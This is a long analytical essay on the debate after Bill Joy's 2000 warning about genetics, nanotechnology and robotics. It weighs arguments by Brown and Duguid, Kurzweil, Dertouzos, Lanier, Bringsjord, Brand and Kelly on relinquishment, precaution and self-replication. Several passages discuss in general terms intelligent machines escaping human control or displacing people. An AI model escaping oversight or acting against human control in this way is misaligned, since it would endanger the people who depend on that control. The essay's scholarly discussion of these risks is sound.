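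Kurzweil and Moravec expected such machines within a few decades, but Holland and Koza did not. Holland said researchers understood intelligence too poorly to get far without better theory. He compared the field to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success. Koza, as one listener remembered, said evolving a program to match about one second of brain activity took some 10¹⁵ operations, which is nearly four months of computing at a hundred million operations a second. Koza's figure was a better reason to expect delay than failure, because a computer a million times faster, which Joy expected by 2030, would do the same work in ten seconds, and anyone can copy a program once it has learned a skill.

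The speakers also argued about relinquishment, which Merkle and Moravec opposed with support from Kurzweil. Koza partly supported Joy, even though he doubted the timetable for intelligent machines. His positions were consistent because the danger of an engineered disease does not depend on intelligent machines.

organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100* is a transcript of Moravec's answer to Joy. Moravec pointed out that the knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere, and that societies had developed defences against bombers much as organisms developed immune systems. If somebody created a disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. He conceded that it might do considerable damage first. He also thought the chance of halting the technologies was "essentially zero", because each small improvement lets one company grow at another's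 expense. The comparison with dynamite misses Joy's main point, because an explosion does not copy itself.

Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle avoided the question. Kurzweil read aloud a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware. But near the end, Kurzweil conceded that it would be naive to pursue every line of research without restraint. The account in the Integrity Papers is openly sympathetic to Joy, but this concession agrees with what Kurzweil wrote elsewhere.

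Kelly answered the symposium's question with a flat no. He expected machines to fill many specialised niches, as calculators had, without any one of them replacing people altogether.

### The household reactor

Twelve days later John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid published the fullest version of the argument that Joy had left society out. Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and directed its research centre in Palo Alto, and Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. Their article, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), recalled that people in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Their book chapter, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), expanded the argument and traced the prediction back to R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech. In 1940 Langer forecast that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car, although most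 families would prefer to travel by nuclear rocket. He also expected classes, cities and nations to disappear. He admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but considered the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, when it actually had about 100.

Brown and Duguid blamed "tunnel vision", meaning following one technology forward while ignoring everything around it. Langer's forecast left out the protesters, regulators, worried neighbours, coal and gas producers, military planners and arms treaties that had all affected nuclear power. Brown and Duguid argued that the underlying error was technological determinism, the belief that technology decides what happens to society, so that one can predict the future by studying machines. Optimists and pessimists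 can both make this error. Brown and Duguid thought that technology and society shape each other, so forecasters have to study both. Their example was the Internet, which many people had expected to free workers from large organisations. But between 1994 and 1999, as Americans went online, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell, for the first time in any five-year period since 1960.

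The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart held a view close to Joy's. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Engelbart (2000) passed on the announcement of the Stanford symposium and asked whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough" to deal with such problems. Brown and Duguid objected to Engelbart's idea that technology was erupting while society fell behind, because it assumes that technology develops by a logic of its own. The same objection applies to Joy's estimate that technology evolves a thousand times faster than culture.

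The household reactor is a weaker example than it looks, because Langer was wrong about engineering as well as society. J. Robert Oppenheimer, his colleague at Caltech, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to run cars or aeroplanes. A forecaster who ignored society but understood reactors would have got this right. More importantly, the world never got household reactors, but by the mid-1980s it had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. A weapon needs only one determined buyer, while a reactor in every home needs millions of willing customers, whom regulators or neighbours can put off.

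Joy was also less of a determinist than Moravec, who thought that nobody could stop the technologies. Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he then proposed limits on the technologies, which would be pointless if technology determined everything. Brown and Duguid complained that he relied on individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work and overlooked institutions. His tone did suggest this, but he had also asked for treaties and inspections.

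Their stronger argument was that Joy's forecast skipped steps. Futurologists, they wrote, tend to count "1, 2, 3 … a million", as though everything after the first few steps were trivial. Joy had gone from genetic engineering to a white plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanomachines, and from peptides that copy themselves to a robot species. Stuart Kauffman, whose article on peptides Joy drew on, was himself unsure whether the finding was important or a mere curiosity.

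If a forecast depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. That is a good reason not to call the outcome inevitable, but an 11 percent chance of human extinction would still be an enormous risk. Joy also described several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough.

### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

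Brown and Duguid thought genetic engineering showed most clearly how society can redirect a technology. In 1999 the companies selling engineered crops had seemed unstoppable. Within about a year, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, Cargill faced protests over its patents, and consumers were boycotting modified food. Archer Daniels Midland turned away grain that it feared might contain StarLink, an engineered maize. Aventis had earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, and dealing with the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions.

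These examples show that the public can stop a product, but somebody who wants to release a plague does not need customers. American regulators had also approved StarLink maize only for animals, yet it got into people's food. The institutions reacted after containment had failed, and a contagious disease, unlike maize, cannot be recalled at that point.

The Monsanto case also counts against More and Postrel, though Brown and Duguid did not draw this conclusion, at least where a few large companies do the research and have reputations to protect. A company that suspends research because the public objects has given up a line of research, as Joy wanted, without a police state forcing it to.

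Nanotechnology was different because there was hardly any of it yet for society to resist. Merkle and Drexler had worked with Brown and Duguid at the Xerox centre, designing molecular machines on a computer and simulating their behaviour. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such devices were possible in theory, but nobody had described a practical way to build them. They thought useful systems were "probably decades away" and advised nanotechnologists to consult the public early, which the crop companies had not done. They were right about the gap between a simulation and a working machine. But Joy expected assemblers within twenty years, so the two forecasts were closer than their tone suggests.

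Brown and Duguid were most dismissive of robotics. They saw software agents, or "bots", as complements to people rather than rivals, because bots were good at sorting and searching, which people do badly, and poor at anything that called for judgement. Robots, they argued, could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They added that people learn to think through their social lives, which robots lack. In their view, artificial life would remain a metaphor for society, and no threat to it, until it could do such things as join a union or survive a committee meeting. The book chapter cites a poll at a robotics conference at MIT in September 2000, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five.

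This was a fair description of the machines of 2000, but Joy was writing about those of 2030. The assumption that robots would remain unable to learn was an extrapolation, as Joy's forecast was, and machine learning has since made that assumption outdated. A machine could also be dangerous without taking part in social life.

Forecasters can also be wrong about society. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported on a panel at which Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, said that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true. He did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. Companies have since spent far more than that trying to build machines that outperform people.

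### Replication and its surroundings

Brown and Duguid's best argument concerned self-replication, on which Joy's whole case depended. They compared him to Thomas Malthus, who reasoned two centuries earlier that population doubles at regular intervals while food production grows by only a fixed amount in each. His figures implied 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold and food production kept up, because farms became more productive and families in industrial towns had fewer children.

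Brown and Duguid argued that no replicator copies itself independently of its surroundings. An aquarium seaweed had spread over the sea floor off France and California because it found a suitable niche without predators. Artificial replicators would be much more fragile, and Merkle had written that existing ones worked only in carefully controlled environments. A virus that is too deadly destroys the hosts it depends on. People can also change the environment in which a disease spreads, as they have with hand washing, sanitary codes and the reporting of infections. Brown and Duguid concluded that society could contain these threats more easily than the threats could destroy it, though they accepted that people might do a great deal of damage.

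This works well against gray goo, because engineers can make a nanomachine depend on a fuel or material that does not occur in nature. It works less well against disease, because a human virus lives in the human body, and there were six billion people. The limit on deadliness also takes time to operate, as Moravec admitted at Stanford. When Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed more than 99 percent of those it infected, and milder strains took over only later. The rabbits survived as a species, which supports Brown and Duguid on extinction. But a disease that killed a tenth of humanity would kill 600 million people, even though society would survive.

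Brown and Duguid did not think society would protect itself automatically, and they wanted people to put as much energy into inventing institutions as into inventing technology. They gave two precedents. In the early twentieth century Americans responded to industrialisation with antitrust laws and with new associations, from the Red Cross to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. After 1945 governments set up bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Their remedy was as vague as Joy's, because they did not say what the equivalent for GNR would be or what powers it would have.

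Brown and Duguid also suggested that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped prevent the futures they predicted by alarming people into action, and they hoped Joy would do the same. Finney had treated the computer failures expected at the turn of the millennium as a false alarm, but Brown and Duguid listed them among the dangers people had forestalled by planning. If they were right, a disaster that fails to happen does not prove the warning was foolish. In the chapter they were more wary of alarm, because Malthus's reasoning had also been used to justify harsh treatment of the poor, and exaggerated fears might make civil liberties seem dispensable.

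In July, Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for advanced computing, likewise disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable. He asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing already raised hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children.

### Dertouzos and Kurzweil

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought that people could not foresee the effects of technology at all. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a two-million-dollar processor, and that the Pentagon backed the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying its contractors more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which nobody had planned. Even in hindsight, people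 could not say whether cars or nuclear power had been good for society on balance, so Joy was asking them to make a judgement about future inventions that they could not make about existing ones.

Dertouzos was equally doubtful about intelligent machines. He wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, just as people do not become smarter by moving their arms faster. He saw no research that would lead to real intelligence, and wanted to wait for evidence that the dangers were not imaginary.

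His first argument weakens the case for continuing as much as the case for stopping, because if nobody can judge the consequences of a technology, nobody can judge that it is safe. His examples, such as radar and nuclear medicine, suggest that research often does unexpected good, but they are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because they all come from a history that people survived. Waiting for evidence is also a poor rule for anything that replicates. Ten doublings before a disaster, there are only about a thousandth as many copies, so the problem may still look small.

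In January 2001 the magazine printed *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a letter from Kurzweil with a rejoinder from Dertouzos. Kurzweil agreed that Joy's remedy was wrong but called Dertouzos short-sighted about the danger. He wrote that machines were already getting smarter, citing a conversation he had held with a German speaker through translation software. Machines did not need human intelligence to be dangerous, he argued, since computer viruses were not very intelligent and replicated anyway. He expected self-replicating nanotechnology in the 2020s, based on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technical progress speeds up exponentially. He also dismissed the argument about foresight as irrelevant, because nobody has to predict every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. This is a good answer, since guarding against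 a disaster only requires foreseeing that disaster.

Dertouzos replied that transistors might multiply exponentially, but the people who used them did not change. He said word processors had not helped anyone write better than Socrates, Descartes or Lao Tzu. He also thought that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matched the ratio of good to evil people, which stayed fairly constant. But even with a constant ratio, total harm can grow if each person can do more of it. If one person in a million would commit mass murder, the world of 2000 had about 6,000 such people. Any one of them might kill millions with a contagious disease, compared with a few people with a knife.

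Dertouzos was more cautious about machine intelligence in the rejoinder than in his column. He wrote that there was no basis for asserting either that it would be achieved or that it would not. That was an honest position, but it did not justify treating the risk as small. Someone who gave machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within thirty years, and a 10 percent chance of ending humanity if it did, could correctly say that the disaster would probably never happen. The risk of extinction would still be one percent, which is more than anyone would accept from a power station.

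The same uncertainty is a better argument for precautions that are useful under many forecasts, such as monitoring disease, than for relinquishment. Nobody knew what people would lose through relinquishment or whether it would work. Dertouzos eventually accepted several such precautions, including regulation, ethical guidelines and technical defences. By then he and Kurzweil disagreed more about the future than about what to do.

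### Lanier on unreliable software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecast because he had a low opinion of software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described Joy's fears as one version of the terror people feel when they consider how fast computer hardware is improving, and he replied that software had not kept up. He called software "brittle" because one small mistake could make a whole program fail, and he said large programs accumulated old code that was hard to change. Without much better software, he argued, machines could not become the brilliant engineers that would take over the world or make biological weapons cheap to design. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the robots, but he was serious when he called the failings of computers the best insurance the species had. But brittle software is poor insurance against accidents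 because it makes them more likely. It also hinders people developing medicines more than people developing weapons, because only medicines have to work without harmful side effects.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the tendency of people absorbed in today's difficulties to underrate long-term progress. He wrote that speech recognition software costing $5,000 in 1985 recognized 1,000 words, while a $50 package in 2001 recognized 100,000. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year. Over thirty years, programmers' productivity would grow 32-fold and processors' price-performance about a billion-fold, so Kurzweil's own figures support Lanier's claim that software lagged far behind hardware. Kurzweil expected to close the gap by copying the methods of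 the human brain and using programs that learn, so that nobody would have to write out every rule.

### Bringsjord's formal critique

In 2005 Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gave a lecture against the robotics part of Joy's argument, and he published the lecture in 2008. He considered Kaczynski's passage about dependence on machines fallacious. He also objected that Joy, Moravec and Hillis had assumed that a person is software that could be moved from one body to another. He argued that nobody had explained consciousness in terms that would apply to a machine, so nobody could assure a person about to be downloaded that they would still exist afterwards.

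Bringsjord added a short argument against computationalism, the theory that the mind is a kind of computation:

1. If computationalism is true, the world's best scientists and engineers will build a machine with human mental powers within *n* years of starting in 1950.
2. They have not done so after *n* years.
3. Computationalism is therefore false.

Bringsjord thought that fifty years was long enough, given that no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. His argument is valid, but its first premise is arbitrary, because engineers cannot work out how long it will take to build a mind from a theory of what the mind is. Language models have since made his evidence about conversation out of date. Bringsjord said that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument, but his doubts about consciousness have a similar weakness. They might show that a person would not survive being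 downloaded, but Joy was afraid of what robots might do, and a robot without consciousness could still be harmful.

On that subject Bringsjord was closer to Joy than his criticism suggests. His slides summarised Joy's view as the claim that nobody can ensure that robots will behave ethically, and he proposed to control them with computational logic. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard objected that an intelligent machine has to learn its own model of the world from experience, and that this model could override rules written in logic. He also complained that Bringsjord had raised Joy's questions only to rebut them. But Bringsjord had concluded that we should fear what some people might do with robots, and in CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity* he also worried about machines doing evil on their own. He said that if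 people totally ignored the problem, "we would cease to exist".

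## Brand, Kelly and Hillis on the speed of change, 2000 to 2010

Danny Hillis, the supercomputer designer whom Joy consulted before writing his essay, did not dispute the forecast that some computer scientists doubted, but it did not frighten him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled flying to Los Angeles for dinner with Hillis and his wife, Pati, and bringing out the passages that had disturbed him. Hillis immediately answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This did not completely surprise Joy, who had seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's book as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. Joy decided that his friend was at peace with the risks and that he himself was not.

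Hillis was talking about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots, and his answer makes most sense for that case. People already accept pacemakers and artificial hips one at a time, and anyone who dislikes the result can refuse the next one. His answer fits an engineered plague less well, because nobody would have time to get used to it.

Even with merging, gradual change is reassuring only if people would notice it going wrong and stop. Kaczynski's passage described people handing decisions to machines one after another, each time for a good reason, until they could not take them back. If each generation gives up only a tenth of the control the last one kept, less than half is left after seven generations. Hillis could have replied that the seventh generation would be content, but that would not show the change was good, because people get used to bad things too. *I believe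 Bill Joy is wrong*, an IT World Canada column that doubted machines would supplant people, still called Hillis's remark about silicon "chilling".

Hillis was more cautious about new technology when he designed his ten-thousand-year clock for the Long Now Foundation. A prototype struck twice on New Year's Eve 1999, and he explained the design in the winter issue of Whole Earth (2000), the magazine that had grown out of Brand's catalogue. He ruled out electronics, partly because it might prove a passing fad over ten thousand years. He also wanted an intelligent stranger to be able to understand the mechanism by looking at it and restart it if it had stopped. This is a stricter standard than getting used to a machine, since most people in rich countries had got used to computers by 2000 but few could have repaired one.

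### Brand's "NOT-SO-FAST button"

Stewart Brand was more worried than Hillis about the pace of change. In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, a June essay for *Time*, Brand (2000) began with how computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology differed from earlier inventions. Telephones, cars, television and jet travel had changed quickly for a while and then settled down once keeping them the same paid better than transforming them, which Brand called "lock-in". He thought the newer technologies would not settle, because people use each generation of them to develop the next. Engineers use the latest chips to design new ones, computers map genes, and one of the first things people would do with a working nanomachine is make better ones.

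Brand did not mention Joy, although he was writing about nearly the same technologies three months after Joy's essay. In March he had joined the discussion on the private *Wired* mailing list. More listed him among those who replied there after Charles Platt criticised the magazine for publishing the essay, but the text of his reply does not seem to be public. Readers have to infer his view of relinquishment from the *Time* essay and his later work.

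Joy feared self-replication, in which one escaped organism or machine would become a trillion, but the self-acceleration that worried Brand could cause problems even if nothing escaped. If only an elite could keep up, Brand wrote, everyone else would understand less and less about how the world worked. Planning would become difficult, and a society that stopped planning would become brittle. It might suffer violent economic swings or stumble into wars with new weapons, or the technologies it relied on might fail on a huge scale. Brand's worry was broader than Joy's, but he offered less support for it. He gave no example of a society that had broken down because its tools improved too fast, although chips had been improving in this way for some thirty-five years.

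He suggested that civilization might need a "NOT-SO-FAST button", but did not say what it would do or who would press it. He immediately gave the arguments against it: rapid progress in computing had produced the Internet, free societies found it hard to slow technology down, and if one country gave up a technology, another would gladly take it on.

He put more trust in unplanned brakes on technology. Ageing populations might tire of new gadgets until demand for change disappeared. Religious conservatives might see radical technologies as a moral threat, and voters might organise single-issue campaigns against them. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, made a similar point more impatiently in his letter to Wired. Joy had written that new technology had no brakes, and Metcalfe replied that of course it did, and that he more often wondered where the "gas pedals" were.

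Tired customers and angry voters would slow change in phones and crops long before they slowed it in weapons, as Brown and Duguid's examples had suggested. Brand also counted terrorists like Kaczynski among the things that might slow change, which is odd, because Joy feared what such people would do with the technologies. Joy had remarked that everyone was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

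Brand expected some technologies to advance quickly and others to stall. Overall he predicted a pace much slower than the optimists expected and "much faster than the pessimists think humanity can bear". The first half of that prediction concerns only speed, while the second also depends on how much speed people can stand. If the pessimists were right about that limit, the pace Brand predicted would end in the disaster they feared. He evidently thought they were wrong, because society keeps renegotiating its agreement with technology, but he did not explain why the negotiations would keep pace with the changes. He also gave no dates or rates, so nobody can check whether he was right.

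### Kelly's feedback loop

Kevin Kelly was more confident that people could learn to steer technology. In *Spiritual Robots*, at the Stanford symposium in April, Kelly (2000) took up Joy's fear of machines that copy themselves and slip out of control. He compared them to children, whom parents train and then have to let go, and said it would be cruel never to let them go. He also proposed a law that a technology is powerful in proportion to how far it is out of control, so a technology that worries nobody is not revolutionary enough. He wanted people to train their machines to be good citizens. The comparison with children is less comforting than he intended, because a child is born with human feelings and grows up slowly among people much like itself, and a robot might have neither advantage.

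Kelly also gave a biological reason for his "no way". He said that one species very rarely replaces another, and that those that die out usually do so because of comets or internal troubles. This was the opposite of Moravec's story about the marsupials of South America. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook partly agreed with Kelly in his letter to *Wired*, writing that competitors always bring a newly dominant species back into balance. But he allowed one possible exception, human intellect, which is awkward because Moravec was predicting machines with more intellect than people.

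In his own letter to Wired in July, Kelly wrote that society had no good way of comparing what people intend a technology to do with what it actually does. He proposed that every new technology come with an "Intended Effects Impact Report" setting out what people expected from it in five years, ten years or a generation. Somebody would measure the results when the time came. Kelly expected the forecasts to be badly wrong at first, but he thought society would reward the most accurate forecasting methods and use them on the next technology.

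StarLink, an engineered maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, shows how this might have worked. Suppose its makers had filed a report before the first planting, promising that farmers would lose less maize to insects and that none of the grain would reach people's food within five years. Suppose one group of forecasters had put the chance that it would reach people's food at 5 percent, and another group at 40 percent. The grain did reach people's food. Kelly did not propose a scoring rule, but a common one squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The first group would score 0.90 and the second 0.36. Regulators would then give more weight to the second group's methods when the next company promised to keep two kinds of grain apart.

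The scheme works here because the mistake was survivable and similar cases would follow. It would teach much less about rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster thinks each powerful new technology has a one in 100 chance of causing a global disaster, and another thinks the chance is one in 1,000. After fifty technologies, the chance of a clean record is 61 percent if the first is right and 95 percent if the second is, so a clean record would do little to show which forecaster is right. A disaster would be better evidence, but there might be no survivors to learn from it. Something that replicates could also spread widely in the five years before anyone checked on it.

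The best defense of Kelly's idea against Joy is that people can still learn from small failures before a large one. For example, forecasters could predict how often pathogens would infect a laboratory's staff, and infection rates that stayed above the forecast would be a useful warning. But this would help more with accidents than with attacks, because a report on intended effects records what the inventors intend, not what a terrorist intends.

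### More choices

Kelly set out the philosophy behind his optimism in "Tools Are the Revolution", his introduction to the winter issue of Whole Earth. He admitted that technologies create as many problems as they solve, and that people respond by making new tools, which create new problems. But he wrote that this cycle still brings progress because each round leaves people with more possibilities. He regarded this as a pure gain, since "More choices are always good."

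An extra choice seldom hurts the person who gets it, but it can easily hurt others. If any biology student could make a contagious disease, many people would gain a choice and everyone would be worse off. Kelly later recognised this, at least in passing, when he wrote that he did not want things that close off other people's options, such as lethal weapons.

Kelly also leaves out the possibility of losing everything at once. In *Technium*, Haldar quotes a later interview in which Kelly called himself a "protopian", someone who expects each year to be very slightly better than the last. Small gains add up if nothing interrupts them. But suppose that every new tool adds one percent to people's choices and also carries a one in 1,000 chance of ending them all. After a thousand tools, any survivors would have about 21,000 times as many choices, but the chance that anyone survived would be only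 37 percent. Kelly's argument is sound for tools whose failures are limited, but it cannot show that Joy's three technologies are of that kind.

### Kaczynski and the Amish

Kelly's fullest answer to Joy came ten years after the essay, in *What Technology Wants* (Kelly, 2010). He used the word "technium" for the whole interconnected system of machines, methods and institutions, and argued that it has tendencies of its own that people can guide but not stop. He discussed Joy by name only briefly, but he gave Kaczynski a chapter, against the advice of friends, and quoted the same passage Joy had about drifting into dependence on machines. He had tried out the chapter on his blog, The Technium, as *The Unabomber Was Right*. Boing Boing (2009) recommended the post in February, then had to add that Kelly thought the bombing was wrong, because many commenters had not read the essay.

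Joy had seen some merit in the passage about how people come to depend on machines, and Kelly, one of the best-known technology optimists, agreed with him and found it hard to argue against. Kelly pointed out that autopilots already flew complicated aircraft, that algorithms ran electrical grids, and that turning off the Internet would be difficult even if people wanted to.

Kelly disagreed with Kaczynski about whether technology makes people less free. He wrote that it closes off some options but opens more. As evidence, he cited the billions of people who leave mountain villages in countries such as Laos, Cameroon and Bolivia for the city, knowing they are giving up clean air and their families' support. Kaczynski himself had filled his cabin with things bought in shops. Kelly also objected that destroying civilization would kill billions of people, as Kaczynski had acknowledged.

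This is a strong case against Kaczynski, but it has little to do with Joy, who did not want to destroy civilization and had spent his career building computers. The migrants' choices show that people prefer a city to a poor village, but not that people would choose to let machines make all the important decisions, or that they would be able to change their minds afterwards. Kelly himself accepted that optional technologies can become compulsory, as cars do when they draw money away from public transport.

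Kaczynski had also claimed that technology is a single system, so nobody can keep its good parts and discard the bad ones. If he was right, selective relinquishment would be impossible. The best evidence against him in Kelly's book is the chapter on the Amish, the Protestant farming communities known for travelling by horse and buggy. Kelly had visited them several times and found them keen tinkerers. One workshop ran its saws and sanders on compressed air from a diesel engine, and a Mennonite family nearby had a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine behind the stable. Many Amish farmers grew genetically modified maize because it suffered less insect damage to its stalks and let them keep using their old harvesting equipment.

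Kelly summed up the Amish rule for new technology as "try first and relinquish later, if need be". Somebody who wants to try a new device asks the bishop, who usually agrees if the person promises to give it up should it harm him or the community. The neighbours then watch what happens. When two ministers who worked as contractors asked for mobile phones, the bishops told them to keep the phones in their drivers' vans. Some Amish tried credit cards but ran up debts that their families had to help pay, so the bishops ruled against the cards. Kelly estimated that the Amish adopt technology about fifty years after other Americans do.

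A *Wired* reader, Robert Baker of the *Village Voice*, had already used the Amish to support Joy. He wrote in July 2000 that a visit to Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, would convince anyone that people can live well even if their community puts some technologies off limits. Kelly admired the contentment of the Amish but thought they gave up too much for it. Their children leave school after the eighth grade, and the girls can expect to become homemakers. The Amish also depend on outsiders to mine their metal, refine their fuel and train their doctors. Kelly doubted that a larger and more varied society could give up technologies together, and had seen no sign of one doing so.

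The Amish method would not have addressed Joy's fears even if everyone had adopted it. Credit-card debt builds up slowly in a few families, where the neighbours can see it, and it stops growing when the family gives up the card. The Amish can also wait fifty years while other people find out what a technology does. A self-replicating organism would expose everyone, including those who chose to wait. But Kelly's account undermines the claim that relinquishment needs a police state. The Amish enforce their rules through shared beliefs and close attention to one another, which works in a parish but would be hard to reproduce among strangers.

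### Bans and Kelly's five steps

Kelly argued from history against Joy's remedy. He looked for every occasion in the previous thousand years when a nation, culture or religious group had prohibited a technology, and found about forty. Japan had banned guns for three centuries, and China had banned ocean-going exploration ships for as long. A guild of scribes had delayed printing in Paris, but only for twenty years. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He concluded that people can postpone technologies but cannot stop them.

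The shortening of bans is partly an illusion, because Kelly plotted only bans that had already ended. A ban that began in 1600 could appear on his chart as lasting four hundred years, but one that began in 1975 could appear only if it had lasted thirty-five years or less. The treaty against biological weapons, Joy's own model, came into force in 1975 and was still in force, so the chart left it out. Kelly also treated postponement as failure. In his closing chapters he compared the pressure of technology to water that will eventually escape but that a dam may hold back for centuries, and Joy would have welcomed a delay that long.

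He was equally critical of the precautionary principle, which he described as a demand that people prove a technology safe before they adopt it. In its place he took up the "proactionary principle", which Max More had proposed in 2004, and reduced More's ten guidelines to five:

1. Anticipate, using forecasts, models and science fiction, and imagine as many horrors as glories.
2. Keep testing a technology for as long as people use it.
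3. Rank the risks, putting proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones and treating natural dangers on the same terms as technological ones.
4. Correct harm quickly and compensate the victims.
5. Find a troublesome technology a better use instead of banning it.

Kelly's first two steps grew out of his letter of 2000, in which he expected forecasters to get much better. By 2010 he thought all precise predictions were wrong, because the important effects of a technology come from its interactions with others. A thousand technologies can form 499,500 pairs, and Kelly had millions of technologies in mind. Nobody could tell from a single motor car that there would be drive-in cinemas or traffic jams. He therefore wanted forecasts to serve as rehearsals, and relied on trying technologies out. This makes the problem of irreversible harm worse, because people would learn about a technology mainly by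 releasing it.

Kelly's example of finding a better use was DDT. Spraying huge quantities of the insecticide on cotton damaged wildlife, but spraying it inside houses had sharply reduced malaria. Kelly blamed excessive precaution for stopping household spraying along with crop spraying, and for many deaths. He was partly right, because aid agencies did refuse to pay for household spraying. But he left out the mosquitoes' growing resistance to DDT, which Joy had mentioned in 2000. Kelly also said the Stockholm Convention of 2001 would phase DDT out altogether, but the treaty allows countries to keep using it against malaria. Governments had moved DDT to a better use by banning the worse one, so Kelly's fifth step, which was meant to replace prohibitions, may depend on them.

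More's original principle addressed irreversible harm more directly than Kelly's version. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More tells decision makers to give priority to "irreversible or persistent impacts over transient impacts", a rule that Kelly's five steps omit. But he also tells them to put immediate threats ahead of distant ones, and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. Joy's disasters would be irreversible, but in 2000 they were also distant and uncertain, so some of More's rules would raise their priority and others would lower it.

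The philosopher Rupert Read takes the other side in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, arguing that precaution escapes the usual criticisms when the possible harm has no clear upper limit. Kelly's favourite comparisons involve harms with a clearer limit. He wrote that robot cars would be an improvement even if they killed half a million people a year, because human drivers kill more. That is reasonable because one car crash does not cause the next, whereas each case of a contagious disease can cause several more.

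The two principles may differ less for ordinary hazards than Kelly thought. Holbrook and Briggle argue that they are not very different when governments make policy. Kelly himself approved of regulation once scientists agreed that something was dangerous, as they had with tobacco and lead in petrol. He disagreed with Joy about what to do before scientists agree.

### Replicators and the right to try things

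Near the end of his discussion, Kelly turned to the self-replicating technologies that Joy had singled out. He added computer viruses and artificial minds to the list, and he accepted much of Joy's account. He wrote that small effects could grow rapidly into large ones and that copies are hard to take back once released. Security experts had told him that no computer worm or virus had ever become extinct. He thought gray goo unlikely, but expected some kinds of nanomachine to breed in the wild, perhaps permanently. He conceded that rapid replication would make it harder to test these technologies in use, the method he had just recommended.

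Kelly nevertheless called a moratorium "exactly the wrong thing to do". He thought the technologies were inevitable and that prohibition would drive them underground. People should engage with them early and train them, as they train children, while they could still influence how the technologies turned out. Kelly was right that people have more influence over a technology they understand, but he did not distinguish between two kinds of early engagement. Researchers can learn a good deal by studying a replicator in a sealed laboratory. They can learn more by releasing it, but they may not be able to reverse the release.

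Michael Lyons, a lawyer at US Surgical, had also objected to the claim of inevitability in a 2000 letter to *Wired*. He argued that if a virus killed everybody, biological evolution would continue but the evolution of computers would stop, and he concluded that computing was still under human control. Kelly could answer that no single person controls it, and that competition between companies and countries has much the same effect as an outside force. That would make a halt difficult to arrange, but it wouldn't make continued development inevitable.

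Brand had reached a similar position the year before, in his book *Whole Earth Discipline*. His vigilance principle, which Kelly quoted with approval, emphasizes people's freedom to try things and relies on "ceaseless, fine-grained monitoring" to correct the problems that emerge. Every judgement that a technology is safe, unsafe or beneficial would remain provisional. Brand had wondered in 2000 about a button to slow technology down, but by 2009 he was urging environmentalists to accept nuclear power and genetically modified crops, largely because climate change frightened him more than either.

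In *The Visionary*, an interview published in Reason the following year, Brand said he aimed to keep options open, a phrasing he credited to Kelly. He thought people should have at least as many choices as they had in the past. He applied this to nuclear waste, which he would leave in dry casks for centuries while people decided what to do with it, and to climate change, which would take away choices that civilization had enjoyed for ten thousand years. He was less wary of genetic engineering, because microbes had always exchanged genes without regulation. But a weapons designer, unlike a microbe, might select genes in order to kill people.

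Brand's test is stricter than Kelly's belief that more choices are always good, because it includes the choices a technology could destroy as well as those it adds. By this test, a self-replicating machine that nobody could recall would be better kept in the laboratory, much as Brand wanted to keep the waste in its casks.

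## Kurzweil and the nanotechnologists on narrower limits and defences, 2000 to 2005

Brand and Kelly wanted people to keep trying new technologies and correct the ones that went wrong, but neither listed machines that nobody should build. Ray Kurzweil and several nanotechnology researchers tried to make such a list. They agreed with Joy that self-replicating technology could be catastrophic, but hoped that people could avoid giving up whole fields by giving up a few dangerous designs and preparing defences.

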